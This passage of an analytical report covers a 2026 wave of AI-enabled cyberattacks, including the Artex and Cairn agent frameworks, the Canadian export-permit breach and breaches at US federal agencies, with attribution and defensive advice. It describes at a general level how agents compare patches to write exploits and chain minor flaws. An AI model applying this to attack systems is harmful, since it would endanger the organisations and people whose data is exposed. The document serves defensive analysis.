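The same Google report describes a more advanced system, which its researchers named "exploit_agent". When a software maker issued a patch, the system compared the old code with the new, worked out which flaw the patch repaired, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google believes this was the first attack in which AI ran every stage without human involvement. Google found the attackers' scripts, along with data on French victims, on a server the attackers used. It inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but programmers copy each other's code, so someone else may have written the comments. Google did not name a group or a government.

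In the last week of November, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several universities in Asia and had allegedly discovered a zero-day with it in the process, according to Greig. Amazon observed the break-ins and the use of Cairn, but inferred the hackers' nationality and the novelty of the flaw. Greig doesn't name the affected product or cite any confirmation from its maker.

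All of these companies sell security services and benefit when customers are worried, which is a reason for caution about words like "first". Their findings are still worth taking seriously because the companies are competitors and have separately reported attackers using these frameworks.

The attacks have reached well beyond North America. According to *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (Marchive, 2026), the wave appeared in Asia in September and then spread. The best-documented case is in South Korea, where financially motivated attackers used Artex against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people, by the FBI's account. Greig reports that attacks involving Artex on Japanese financial institutions also caused a national scandal. The European Commission has confirmed an attack in which the intruders used AI. Faisal says Microsoft connected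 Artex to that attack, but his summary is the only source for this claim. On November 30, Ghana reported an attack on its financial system and Canada disclosed an AI-assisted breach. Greig mentions the two countries together, but no evidence has appeared so far that AI played a part in the attack on Ghana.

### Do the frameworks change only speed and scale?

CISA's main finding is that agentic offensive frameworks "do not change" attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organizations and try a wider range of ways into each. Microsoft likewise says that Artex introduces no new attack techniques. The FBI's list of what Artex's agents have done supports this. The agents used methods that attackers have relied on for decades: they guessed weak administrator passwords, used passwords that programmers had left in a web page's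 code, and uploaded files to servers that should have required a login but didn't.

Amazon's report of a possible zero-day is the obvious challenge. How serious it is for CISA's finding depends on what happened at the universities:

- Cairn may have found a new flaw in a product that many organizations use. This would count against CISA, because the framework would have added to the set of flaws that attackers can use.
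- The hackers may have found the flaw themselves and used Cairn only to exploit it. People have found zero-days for as long as there has been software to attack, so this would leave CISA's finding intact.
- The flaw may have been in software that the universities wrote for their own use, where a new flaw is common and affects few others.
- The software's maker may already have issued a patch, in which case the flaw wasn't a zero-day at all.

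The first possibility is plausible. Many new flaws are new instances of an old mistake, like the missing check in the ministry's upload page, and agents that can find such a mistake in one organization's website can also look for it in a commercial product. CISA could correctly reply that the kinds of flaws haven't changed, but that wouldn't help a university whose supplier has no patch.

Google's figures also suggest that more new flaws are reaching attackers. Otto reports that the company counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A single month is a small sample, and better detection could explain part of the rise. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found, but a rise is what one would expect if AI had made zero-days easier to find.

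CISA's finding is probably right about most of the incidents the agency handled through November, but it is less reliable as a forecast. By the end of 2027, AI agents will likely have found a good number of the zero-days that attackers use.

The finding also understates the change, because a large enough increase in scale changes who gets attacked. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) relays an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only routine scanning. Agents are now cheap enough that attackers can use them to study an unimportant organization's forgotten websites and homemade software as closely as a person would study a bank's. Organizations that relied on obscurity have lost that protection, even though the attackers' techniques are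 old.

If the techniques are mostly old, the old defenses should still work, and CISA recommends them. It tells organizations to take machines off the public internet where they can, patch the most dangerous flaws first, and require logins that a stolen password can't defeat. It also advises them to give each account only the access it needs and to divide their networks into parts. These last two measures matter most against a zero-day, because they limit what an intruder can reach after getting in through a flaw that nobody could have patched. In one intrusion the FBI describes, Artex's agents tried to move to the servers that control a network's user accounts, but security software on the machines blocked them.

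Artex does not hide its activity by default, according to Microsoft, and it sends many unusual requests in a short time. CISA therefore recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. Blocking the attacking addresses is less useful, because researchers have seen agents replace a blocked address within minutes. Defenders also can't rely on every attack being conspicuous. An operator can presumably slow the agents down to avoid detection, and the intrusions that investigators know about are likely to be the ones that were easiest to notice.

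Even an easily detected attack can succeed if nobody has the authority to stop it in time. Roth points out that an alarm may go off within seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." CISA tells organizations to choose in advance who may act during an attack, approve and test the steps they may take, and rehearse them. In the ministry's case, a technician on the night shift could then disconnect the upload server without first waking a director.

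## The break-in at Canada's government networks

In November 2026, Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, had to take down New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL) after intruders got into it. NEXCOL is a public web system, much like the imaginary ministry's upload server, that companies use to apply for permits to export military and other sensitive goods. The government later said that the breach affected about 125,000 documents. It also said that attackers on its networks appeared to be using AI tools, but in its first statements it gave no reasons for thinking so.

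### From the first warnings to the count of documents

The first public sign of trouble came on September 29, after reports that AI agents might be probing public websites, including the Canadian government's. In its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time." It added that such websites routinely receive automated and possibly malicious requests.

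In late October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) warned that AI agents were speeding up cyberattacks. The Cyber Centre's November 21 advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), reported that servers running Artex had been targeting Canadian organizations in several sectors for months. The advisory stressed that being targeted doesn't mean being broken into, but told anyone running an internet-facing application, database or cloud service to assume the activity could affect them. That advice applies to NEXCOL, which is an internet-facing application.

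By then the government was probably already dealing with intruders. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), dated November 30, officials had detected unauthorized activity inside government networks over "the past several weeks". That would normally mean since late October or early November, after the September reassurance, but the statement gives no exact start date, so the intruders could have entered earlier.

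According to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), the ministry learned of the NEXCOL breach on Wednesday, November 25, took the system offline, and restored all services on Saturday, November 28. The minister, Anita Anand, did not say when the break-in happened. The intruders may have had access for an hour or for months, which affects how much they could have copied.

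The government disclosed the break-in on the evening of Monday, November 30. The next morning, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that the attackers had compromised some data, but did not describe it or say how many people it concerned (ABC News, *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack*, 2026). Later that day, Anand said the breach affected roughly 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organizations (Caruso-Moro and Niari, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*, 2026).

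On December 3, the Cyber Centre said it knew of no other incident in which attackers had compromised information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). A day later, NetNewsLedger ran the headline *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026). The unauthorized activity may have extended beyond that department, because officials had described it as taking place in government networks generally. The count of affected documents went from nothing to 125,000 in a day, so it could well change again.

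Many news reports called the documents stolen. SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the defense minister said the attackers stole data, whereas Carney spoke of "compromised" data, a vaguer term. An intruder can compromise a document by copying it, reading it or changing it. Copying is the most likely here, since 125,000 documents are too many to read during a break-in. Changed documents would be a problem for a permit system, because a forged approval could let a shipment leave the country.

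### What the permit files can reveal

Exporters use NEXCOL to apply for export permits, permits to import arms, and related certificates. There were 5,724 export permit applications in 2025, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada's Military Export Permit System* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article. Besides weapons, the products include nuclear reactors, according to a caption in The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). Export controls also apply to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as some sensors and machine tools.

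The filing requirements for export permits give a fair idea of what the 125,000 documents contain. An application normally names the foreign buyer and the final user, describes the goods, and gives their quantity and value. The exporter may attach a contract, technical specifications, and a signed statement from the buyer about what the goods are for.

If a European ally ordered 60 replacement gun sights for its armored vehicles from a Canadian company, the file would show which ministry was buying, which model it used and how many it needed. One order reveals little, but several years of orders could help a hostile intelligence service estimate how many vehicles the ally keeps running and which supplier it can't do without. The service could then break into that supplier, or send the buyer a convincing phishing email that quotes a real permit number.

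Files on nuclear exports could similarly help identify a power plant's suppliers. If the files include refused applications, a country under sanctions could learn what made officials suspicious and set up a front company that avoids it.

The damage has limits. A system that companies access over the internet is unlikely to hold classified material. Canada has also long let companies export most military goods to the United States without a permit, so the files probably reveal less about American purchases than about those of European allies.

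It is hard to tell how much of the archive the intruders reached. At the 2025 rate of applications, 125,000 documents would cover about one year if each application came with 22 documents, or more than four years if each came with five.

It is also unclear whom the figure of 4,600 counts. Anand first ordered officials to contact "impacted users", which suggests exporters with accounts. If the 4,600 are all account holders, the figure excludes the foreign ministries and companies named in their files. Those buyers have the most reason to worry about the breach, and would depend on Canada or their Canadian supplier to tell them.

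### What the shutdowns cost

Much of the known disruption came from the defenders' own precautions. The chief information officer's office said it might take public web pages and services offline while staff installed patches. Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* lists the defense department's recruitment site among those that went down. The Cyber Centre later said the site had gone offline as a precaution because of suspicious activity and had lost no data.

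Carney told reporters that countries everywhere were installing "a series of patches and fixes" and that this often meant suspending services, because governments now have to act much faster. An agency that has to take a site down for an hour to install a patch would normally choose a quiet night and warn users in advance, but it can't wait if it fears an attack that same afternoon.

The NEXCOL outage probably did little harm. If the system went offline on the day the ministry found the breach, it was down for about three days, two or three of them working days. Canadian companies filed about 23 export applications per working day in 2025, so the outage would have delayed roughly 45 to 70 applications. Permits often take days or weeks to process anyway, and most exporters could handle the delay.

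The effect of closing the recruitment site is harder to estimate. Canada's armed forces have struggled for years to recruit enough people, and some people who find the application page closed won't try again.

The European Commission's disruption lasted much longer than Canada's, though the Commission had several systems to check and Canada restored only one, NEXCOL, in days. The Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on October 22, shut down several applications, and had most of them running again by November 19, ABC News reported.

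The shutdowns also suggest that at least some public services were running with known flaws, because staff could install patches only if the software makers had already issued them. NEXCOL may not have been one of those services, since the intruders might have used a stolen password or a zero-day.

### How strong is the evidence for AI?

The chief information officer's office said the unauthorized activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", and Anand used almost the same words. As ThreatRoundup points out, neither statement explains the claim. Neither identifies the tool the attackers used, the flaw they exploited or the servers they attacked from.

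Anand's claim was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Anand attributed the activity across government networks to AI-enabled tools, and said that officials uncovered the NEXCOL breach after detecting this activity. Both probably belong to one campaign. The Canadian Press, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, described the attack on NEXCOL as part of a broader pattern that the government had detected. Taken literally, though, Anand's statement could also describe an ordinary break-in that investigators found while looking into something else.

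"AI-enabled" could mean that agents carried out most of the intrusion, or only that a person asked a chatbot to write a script. In its November advisory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said that attacks were not yet fully autonomous because people still directed them, but that machines did more of the work in between. Five days earlier, Google had reported what it believed was a fully automated attack, so the advisory's general description may already have been out of date.

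Several kinds of evidence could settle how the attackers used AI against NEXCOL:

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to NEXCOL from a server known to run Artex or a similar framework | The attackers had such a tool | Whether a person carried out the important steps by hand |
| Logs in which each request responds to the last error message within seconds | Software was adjusting the attack by itself | Whether a language model or an older program with many built-in rules was doing it |
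| Instructions to the agents, recovered from the attackers' own server | What people asked for and what the agents did | Very little, if the records are complete |
| Account records from the company that provides the model | Much the same | Everything, if the attackers ran the model on their own machines |

The government most likely has evidence of the first kind. The Cyber Centre can evidently recognize these servers, because it counted them. About 46 percent of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it observed worldwide was associated with Artex, 28 percent with Cyber Strike AI and 14 percent with PentAGI. A match between one of these servers and the activity on government networks would justify saying that the attackers "appear" to be using AI, but not a stronger claim. The tool wouldn't have to be Artex, which accounts for less than half of the total.

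Officials had a legitimate reason to withhold the details. The investigation was still under way, and publishing them would have told the intruders how they were detected. But officials also had a motive to emphasize AI, since falling victim to a new kind of weapon is less embarrassing than leaving an old flaw unpatched. The chief information officer's office did acknowledge that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and said that AI helped attackers find and use them faster.

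AI tools probably played some part. The Cyber Centre reported Artex servers aimed at Canadian organizations before the ministry had a breach to explain, and CISA was handling numerous similar incidents in the United States that same month. It is much less certain how much of the work AI did, because an outsider cannot tell whether agents found the way into NEXCOL or only sped up a job that a skilled person would have finished anyway.

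### Who was behind it

The government had not identified the attackers when Carney confirmed the loss of data on December 1, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The Cyber Centre hadn't attributed the earlier Artex activity against Canadian organizations either.

The Cyber Centre's advisory says Chinese state hackers are almost certainly the greatest continuing cyberespionage threat to Canada, and it cites Microsoft's finding that Storm-0940 used Artex. Neither remark accuses China of the breach at the ministry, which had not yet discovered the breach when the Cyber Centre wrote the advisory. The Cyber Centre also described the Chinese operations it had warned about in the past as distinct from the AI-assisted activity in the advisory.

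The choice of target seems to point to spies, who would have more use for a list of arms buyers than most criminals. But criminals could also use the files to blackmail exporters. The target is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because attack frameworks can pick out systems that are exposed and vulnerable. An attacker who ran AI agents against every Canadian government address might have ended up in NEXCOL because it was the easiest to enter.

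A Chinese state group is still the most likely single culprit, mainly because such groups are the best-documented users of Artex. This is a guess based on past cases, and it assumes the attackers used Artex, which is unconfirmed.

Around the same time, in late November, an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department forced some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Canada did not link its own case to the British or European ones in its November 30 statement. The timing could be explained by one group attacking several governments, or by many unrelated groups that had downloaded the same free tools.

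Carney took a harder line on December 3, telling reporters that Canada also had offensive cyber capabilities and would use them "if appropriate". This was probably a general warning, but it might mean that the government knew more than it had published, since retaliation requires knowing whom to target. Anand planned to raise collective responses to cyberattacks at a meeting of NATO foreign ministers on December 2.

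### Criticism of the disclosure

Within two days of the announcement, Quintet (2026) complained in *Canada Cyberattack* that companies still needed to know what the intruders had taken and when the government would tell them. Anand had partly answered this on December 1 by saying that the ministry had directly contacted everyone affected. But a company needs to know which of its documents the intruders reached before it can warn a customer or change a delivery plan. The average is only about 27 documents per person or organization, so the ministry should be able to give each one a list.

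Carney's broader answer was that Canada had "very strong cyberdefences", that the threat had changed dramatically in six months, and that officials would take further steps. He also noted that the national security strategy, published four weeks earlier, had identified the threat. That strategy and the Cyber Centre's warnings make it hard to argue that the attack came as a surprise. A government that understands a threat may still need months to patch thousands of systems, but it has less excuse for being slow to tell people about a breach.

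The timing of the notices is the weakest part of the response. Anand ordered officials to contact affected users on November 30, five days after the ministry discovered the breach and two days after it reopened NEXCOL. Some exporters may therefore have used the system again that weekend without knowing about the breach.

When NEXCOL reopened, the ministry could have put a short notice on the login page telling exporters to be suspicious of emails that mentioned their permits. Investigators still had to work out whose files the intruders had reached, but the notice did not need a count of documents. An early announcement might also have alerted attackers who were still inside other government networks, though they could already see that NEXCOL had gone offline.

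## The breaches of U.S. federal agencies

Americans first learned of several of their government's breaches in fall 2026 from reporters, whereas Canada's government announced its breach itself. Nextgov first reported an intrusion at the Department of Agriculture, CNN first reported one at the FBI, and The New York Times first reported one at the CIA. On December 1, Greig listed these three agencies alongside the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, the federal courts, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies.

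The dates in the table show when each breach became public, which may have been weeks after the intruders got in.

| Agency | Public since | System | Known effect | Stated link to AI or a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | November 19 | Farm payment, loan and aid tools | Offline for days | Artex and China-linked hackers suspected |
| FBI | November 20 | National Crime Information Center | Unknown | Artex and China-linked hackers suspected |
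| CIA, ODNI and a third spy agency | November 24 | Open-source intelligence analysis system | Some unclassified data exposed | Artex and China-linked hackers suspected |
| Defense | By December 1 | Unknown | Sensitive data on 3 million people exposed | None |
| Treasury | By December 1 | Systems of its financial crimes network | Taken offline | None |
| Transportation | October 14 | Motus, a registration system | Unknown | None |
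| Federal courts | By December 1 | Bankruptcy courts | Outage | None |
| Justice | By December 1 | Its firearms and explosives bureau | Unknown | Qilin, a ransomware gang |
| FBI, earlier breach | September 23 | Unknown | Unknown | ShinyHunters, a criminal group |

### Breaches with no stated link to AI

The Pentagon's breach may have affected the most people. Greig links to an ABC News report that puts the number at 3 million; the Canadian case involved 4,600 people and organizations. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, took systems offline after an incident. As in Canada, the shutdown may have been a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone stole data. The Transportation case involved Motus, where trucking companies register, and the contractor Senture.

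Greig mentions these breaches in an article about AI-assisted attacks, but CISA's alert is only weak evidence that AI played a part in all of them. The alert names no victims and covers incidents at agencies of the "federal civilian executive branch", which includes the Treasury, Transportation and Justice departments but not the military or the courts. It therefore makes AI involvement somewhat more likely in the breaches of those three departments, but it is no evidence about the Pentagon or the bankruptcy courts.

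Two cases look like ordinary crime. Greig's link for the Justice Department connects an attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives with Qilin, a gang that uses ransomware to lock victims' files until they pay. The older case is a September hack of the FBI, which Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, attributed to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, counted two recent intrusions at the FBI, and the September hack was probably the earlier one.

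Criminals can use AI as well, and Microsoft has found criminal gangs running Artex. But nobody has publicly reported that Qilin or ShinyHunters used it in these attacks.

The table leaves out the National Security Agency because accounts conflict. Starks lists an intrusion there, but officials told The New York Times that a cyberattack did not cause a days-long outage of the agency's internal classified network. Starks and the officials may be describing different events. Officials said hackers did not cause other failures that alarmed the public that month, and blamed one of them, a nationwide grounding of flights, on router maintenance.

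### The intrusions at Agriculture, the FBI and the CIA

On November 19, *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on an email saying that the Agriculture Department's security center had "uncovered a security incident". It was unclear who was responsible or whether they had taken any data. The next day, two former officials told NBC News that the attack had hit the system that pays farmers, according to *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say* (Henderson, 2026), which added that the department had reset every database password. Staff might do that because they know an intruder has stolen passwords or because they can't rule it out. Meanwhile, farmers couldn't check their loans and aid as an enrollment deadline approached.

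CNN reported on November 20 that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its National Crime Information Center, and President Donald Trump seemed to confirm it a day later, telling Fox News, "I don't like that." The center holds records on criminal suspects that federal, state and local police share. An officer at a traffic stop can use it to check whether the driver is wanted. An intruder who copied the records could warn suspects, and one who could change them might delete a warrant. There is no public evidence that either happened.

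The system at the CIA searches public and commercial material, such as news, social media posts and satellite images, for intelligence. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report of November 24, says the breach also affected ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. People familiar with the case believed the intruders had used Artex. Investigators hadn't identified them, but two of these people said early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China.

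### What officials told The New York Times on December 4

Ten days later the paper reported that officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible. It now also included the FBI and Agriculture cases. The fullest summary is *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS.

The officials were not equally sure about all three cases. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), they were quite confident about the intelligence system, but said only that China-linked hackers had "likely" attacked the FBI database. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) attributes the claims about the FBI and Agriculture to "some officials and experts", so other officials may disagree or not know.

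The paper reported that it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier Chinese campaigns. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department didn't respond. IANS reported that none of the agencies had publicly named a culprit by that Friday evening.

The officials also didn't specify what "affiliated with China" meant. The hackers could work for the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian spy agency), the military, or a private contractor serving both. Such contractors are common. CTV News noted in August that files leaked from one Chinese company in 2024 listed police, intelligence and military organizations among its clients.

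Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the paper that China opposes disinformation spread for political purposes and "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China." Liu also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. The part of the reply that IANS relays doesn't address any of the three breaches specifically.

### How strong is the case against China?

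Officials based their view on the use of Artex, other forensic details from the break-ins, and the choice of targets, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026). YAC News is little known, but its summary matches the better-known outlets' reports where they overlap.

The use of Artex is weak evidence of Chinese state involvement, since anyone could download it. Of the six groups Microsoft has seen using the tool, two are backed by the Chinese state, two are North Korean, and two are criminal. If those six were the only suspects and all were equally likely, the chance that a Chinese state group was behind a given Artex attack would be one in three.

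SpyCloud, a Texas security company, studied a server that the hackers appeared to be renting and found that activity there matched the working day in China. AI agents can work around the clock, so a daily rhythm probably reflects the people directing them. But many other countries have similar hours. North Korea is one hour ahead of China, and Cambodia, where one of the criminal gangs is based, is one hour behind. The finding counts against hackers in Europe or the Americas, unless they work nights, but does much less to identify which Asian group was responsible.

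Two of the three targets fit espionage. A foreign intelligence service would like to know what CIA analysts are researching, and the FBI's database might show whether American police are looking for one of the service's agents. The farm payment system is a stranger choice, since it would seem more attractive to criminals, who could use bank details or redirect payments. Spies' AI agents might have entered it only because they found it open, as may have happened with Canada's export permit system.

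Joe Lin, whose company Twenty develops offensive cyber tools in the United States, told Nextgov that attackers who use Artex give up stealth and depth for speed, as Constantin reports. That tradeoff is a poor fit for a spy who hopes to read an agency's files for years, but it might suit a contractor paid per system breached, or an intelligence service that expects to lose access quickly and wants to copy what it can. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers" to adopt a better tool.

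The strongest evidence of Chinese involvement may be forensic details that officials haven't published. A server also used in an earlier Chinese intrusion, for example, would be stronger evidence than a shared tool. Officials grew more confident between November 24 and December 4, which suggests that investigators found something of this kind. China-linked hackers probably broke into the CIA system, and more likely than not they also attacked the FBI database. On the public evidence, the odds are closer to even in the Agriculture case.

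A recent mistake by the Justice Department is another reason for caution. In August the department accused a Nanjing company of running hacking platforms for China's security ministry and military, and announced that hackers had breached a list of American institutions. YAC News reports that the department then corrected the announcement because the company's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them.

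Other public findings don't supply the missing information. Pavithran notes in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's November 13 warning about Artex didn't connect the tool with breaches of federal agencies or attribute those breaches to China. Microsoft's findings about a China-aligned group that used Artex don't show that the same group attacked the agencies.

### Were the systems classified?

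The New York Times called the CIA and FBI systems "sensitive networks" in the opening of its December report, a passage quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Reuters repeated the phrase. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carried the Reuters story under a page headline that described the systems as "classified", although the text kept the word "sensitive".

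The headline is almost certainly wrong about the CIA. A source told Starks that the hack involved neither classified networks nor classified information. A CIA official also described the network as unclassified to the Washington Examiner, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). The official quoted in KIRO 7's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) said only that there had been no "disruptions" to classified systems, which doesn't rule out that classified data was secretly copied. The other two statements do, if accurate. These sources all work for the agencies or have inside knowledge of the case, so they may have wanted to limit the embarrassment, but no reporter has produced evidence against their statements.

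Thousands of police departments use the FBI's crime database, so it can't be as secret as a spy agency's files, but its records are still confidential.

Unclassified data can also be valuable. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns what American intelligence cares about and what it overlooks. If CIA analysts suddenly began buying satellite images of one Chinese shipyard, China would learn from the purchases that the agency had noticed something there, even though anyone can buy the images. Bernstein added that such systems are hard to protect because they must connect to the public internet to work.

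### What was public on December 2

When the article about NATO's spending appeared on December 2, the intrusions at Agriculture, the FBI and the CIA were already public. It was also known that people familiar with the CIA case suspected Artex and saw early signs of Chinese involvement, and that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal civilian agencies. Two days later, The New York Times reported that officials were growing more confident about China's involvement.

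That was enough to support Defense One's subheading, which said AI had played a part in recent penetrations of American systems. No one had yet publicly tied Artex to the FBI or Agriculture breaches. The NATO official may have known more, because the United States shares intelligence with its allies, but the published accounts of the remarks don't suggest it. The December 4 report therefore can't explain what the official said, and isn't evidence that NATO attributes the American breaches to China.

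### Why so many breaches at once?

Officials and researchers told The New York Times that so many successful intrusions at once were unusual for Chinese hackers, and that AI seemed to have made it easier to get in. Constantin reports that the newspaper's sources thought AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Others blame cuts to America's defenses, or think the public is simply hearing more about a routine problem.

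The best evidence that attackers have improved comes from outside the federal government. Greig reports that dozens of countries have seen AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks. U.S. budget cuts can't have caused the attacks abroad. Companies that help victims recover from attacks also told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

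With that increase, if these companies handled 100 breaches in a month last year, they would now handle between 130 and 200. The additional cases would make up 23 to 50 percent of the total, so even if AI caused all of them, at least half of the current breaches would have happened at last year's rate. The figures cover only one month, and they describe the companies' clients rather than federal agencies, but they are a good reason not to assume that an unexplained breach involved AI.

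Chinese hacking was also growing before tools like Artex existed, and that trend might account for some of the current wave of breaches. The Daily Herald reported in 2025 that CrowdStrike, a security company, had detected more than 330 hacks by suspected Chinese government actors in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. Officials said in 2025 that bursts of espionage are typical when a new president takes office, but that can't explain a wave nearly two years into Trump's term.

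The argument that U.S. cyber defenses have weakened centers on CISA. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the reported intrusions "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild the agency. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, job cuts have depleted CISA, and it hasn't had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. The committee's Democrats also want to extend a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information.

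Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, but the complaint has support from the officials who spoke for the Daily Herald's article. They said that major staff cuts at CISA had disrupted some of the coordination of responses to attacks. That was more than a year before Artex came out. The White House has also had turnover. Trump recently made Jay Clayton acting cyber director, in addition to his job as director of national intelligence.

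Each agency runs its own network, and CISA's responsibilities for federal networks mainly cover civilian agencies. Staff cuts there could plausibly have left the Agriculture Department with less help finding flaws or spotting the intruders, but they are a poor explanation for breaches at the CIA or the Pentagon, which have their own defenders. No public account of any of the breaches identifies a warning that CISA missed or a service it had stopped providing.

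Asked about the FBI database breach on November 22, Clayton told ABC that "cyberincidents" had long been part of American life and that the bureau was handling this one "in the ordinary course". As intelligence director and acting cyber director, Clayton has an interest in calming the public, but The New York Times also noted that breaches of federal agencies are not uncommon.

A larger share of breaches is probably coming to light than in earlier years. After the grounding of flights and the other outages, reporters had good reason to ask about computer failures, and officials had more reason to discuss them. Attackers' noisy tools also make intrusions easier to notice. In earlier years, two break-ins could have gone undetected for every one that made the news, and the attacks would not have been seen as a wave.

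More media attention can explain the number of headlines better than the extra work for companies that clean up after attacks, because victims call those companies when they find an intruder, whether or not a reporter knows about it. Easier detection might account for some of that work, but probably not for all of a doubling in one year. The most likely explanation is therefore that AI-equipped attackers were the main cause of the increase, and that greater attention made the federal part of it look more sudden than it was.

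Better attackers and weaker defenders may both have contributed to the same break-in. Constantin reports that Artex typically bombards a target with exploits for known flaws that the owner hasn't patched. If the hackers entered the farm payment system this way, they needed both a fast tool and a flaw the department hadn't patched. The Agriculture Department could show how much each contributed by publishing which flaw the intruders used, when a patch became available, and why its staff hadn't installed it.

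## How much time defenders have to repair a flaw

Ellermann-Kingombe's remark about years shrinking to hours or minutes covers two periods. In RT's account, years could once pass between attackers finding a flaw and using it, and security staff had weeks or months to repair it. The time security staff have begins only when they learn of the flaw.

Defenders therefore don't always lose time when attackers wait less before exploiting a flaw. If a spy agency finds the missing check in the ministry's upload software and keeps it secret for three years, the ministry can't use those years to repair it, because nobody there knows about the flaw. The claim matters most once the software's maker announces the flaw and issues a patch, because attackers then try to exploit the flaw before defenders install the patch.

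### From discovery to installation

Discovery comes when someone notices the missing check, whether that person works for the maker, a security company or an enemy. Disclosure comes when the finder tells the maker, usually in private, and someone later announces the flaw publicly. Then somebody writes an exploit, the maker releases a patch, and the ministry's staff install it.

A flaw's disclosure, patch and exploit can come in different orders. With a zero-day, the exploit comes before the patch and often before any disclosure. In many other cases, the maker discloses the flaw and releases the patch on the same day, and attackers then start work on an exploit, often by studying the patch.

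| Stage | What AI can speed up for attackers | What AI can speed up for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching software for unknown flaws | Searching the same software first |
| Disclosure | Picking useful flaws out of thousands of notices | Matching notices to the organization's own machines |
| Exploit | Writing attack code and combining minor flaws | Proving that a reported flaw is real |
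| Patch release | Working out the flaw from the patch | Writing and testing the repair |
| Installation | Finding machines that still lack the patch | Checking that the patch breaks nothing |

In a June statement on advanced AI models, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said AI helps attackers find weaknesses and combine them, a technique called vulnerability chaining. One flaw might reveal the names of a server's users, and another might let any user become an administrator. Staff may put both near the bottom of the repair list because neither looks dangerous alone.

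Defenders can use AI at most of the same stages. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists validating vulnerabilities and developing and testing fixes among the uses of the company's models. Communications Security Establishment Canada, the intelligence agency that includes the Cyber Centre, uses two AI agents to write rules for detecting attacks. One agent drafts a rule, the other runs variants of the attack in a test environment to see whether the rule catches them, and an analyst reviews the result. This kind of work typically takes several hours to a week. A good rule can protect a server while its staff wait for a patch.

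Attackers still gain more from AI than defenders do after a flaw is disclosed, because they can automate their whole process. A failed exploit wastes only a little computing time before the AI agent tries again. Defenders need permission to install a patch, since a faulty one can stop a payroll system or a fuel depot, and AI does little to shorten the wait for that permission.

### Can the time really fall to hours?

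Defenders had little time to repair some flaws even before attackers had useful AI. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, attackers around the world began using Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of Java software, within about a day of its public disclosure. That exploit was unusually easy to write. AI could make attacks this fast common for flaws that used to take a skilled person weeks to exploit.

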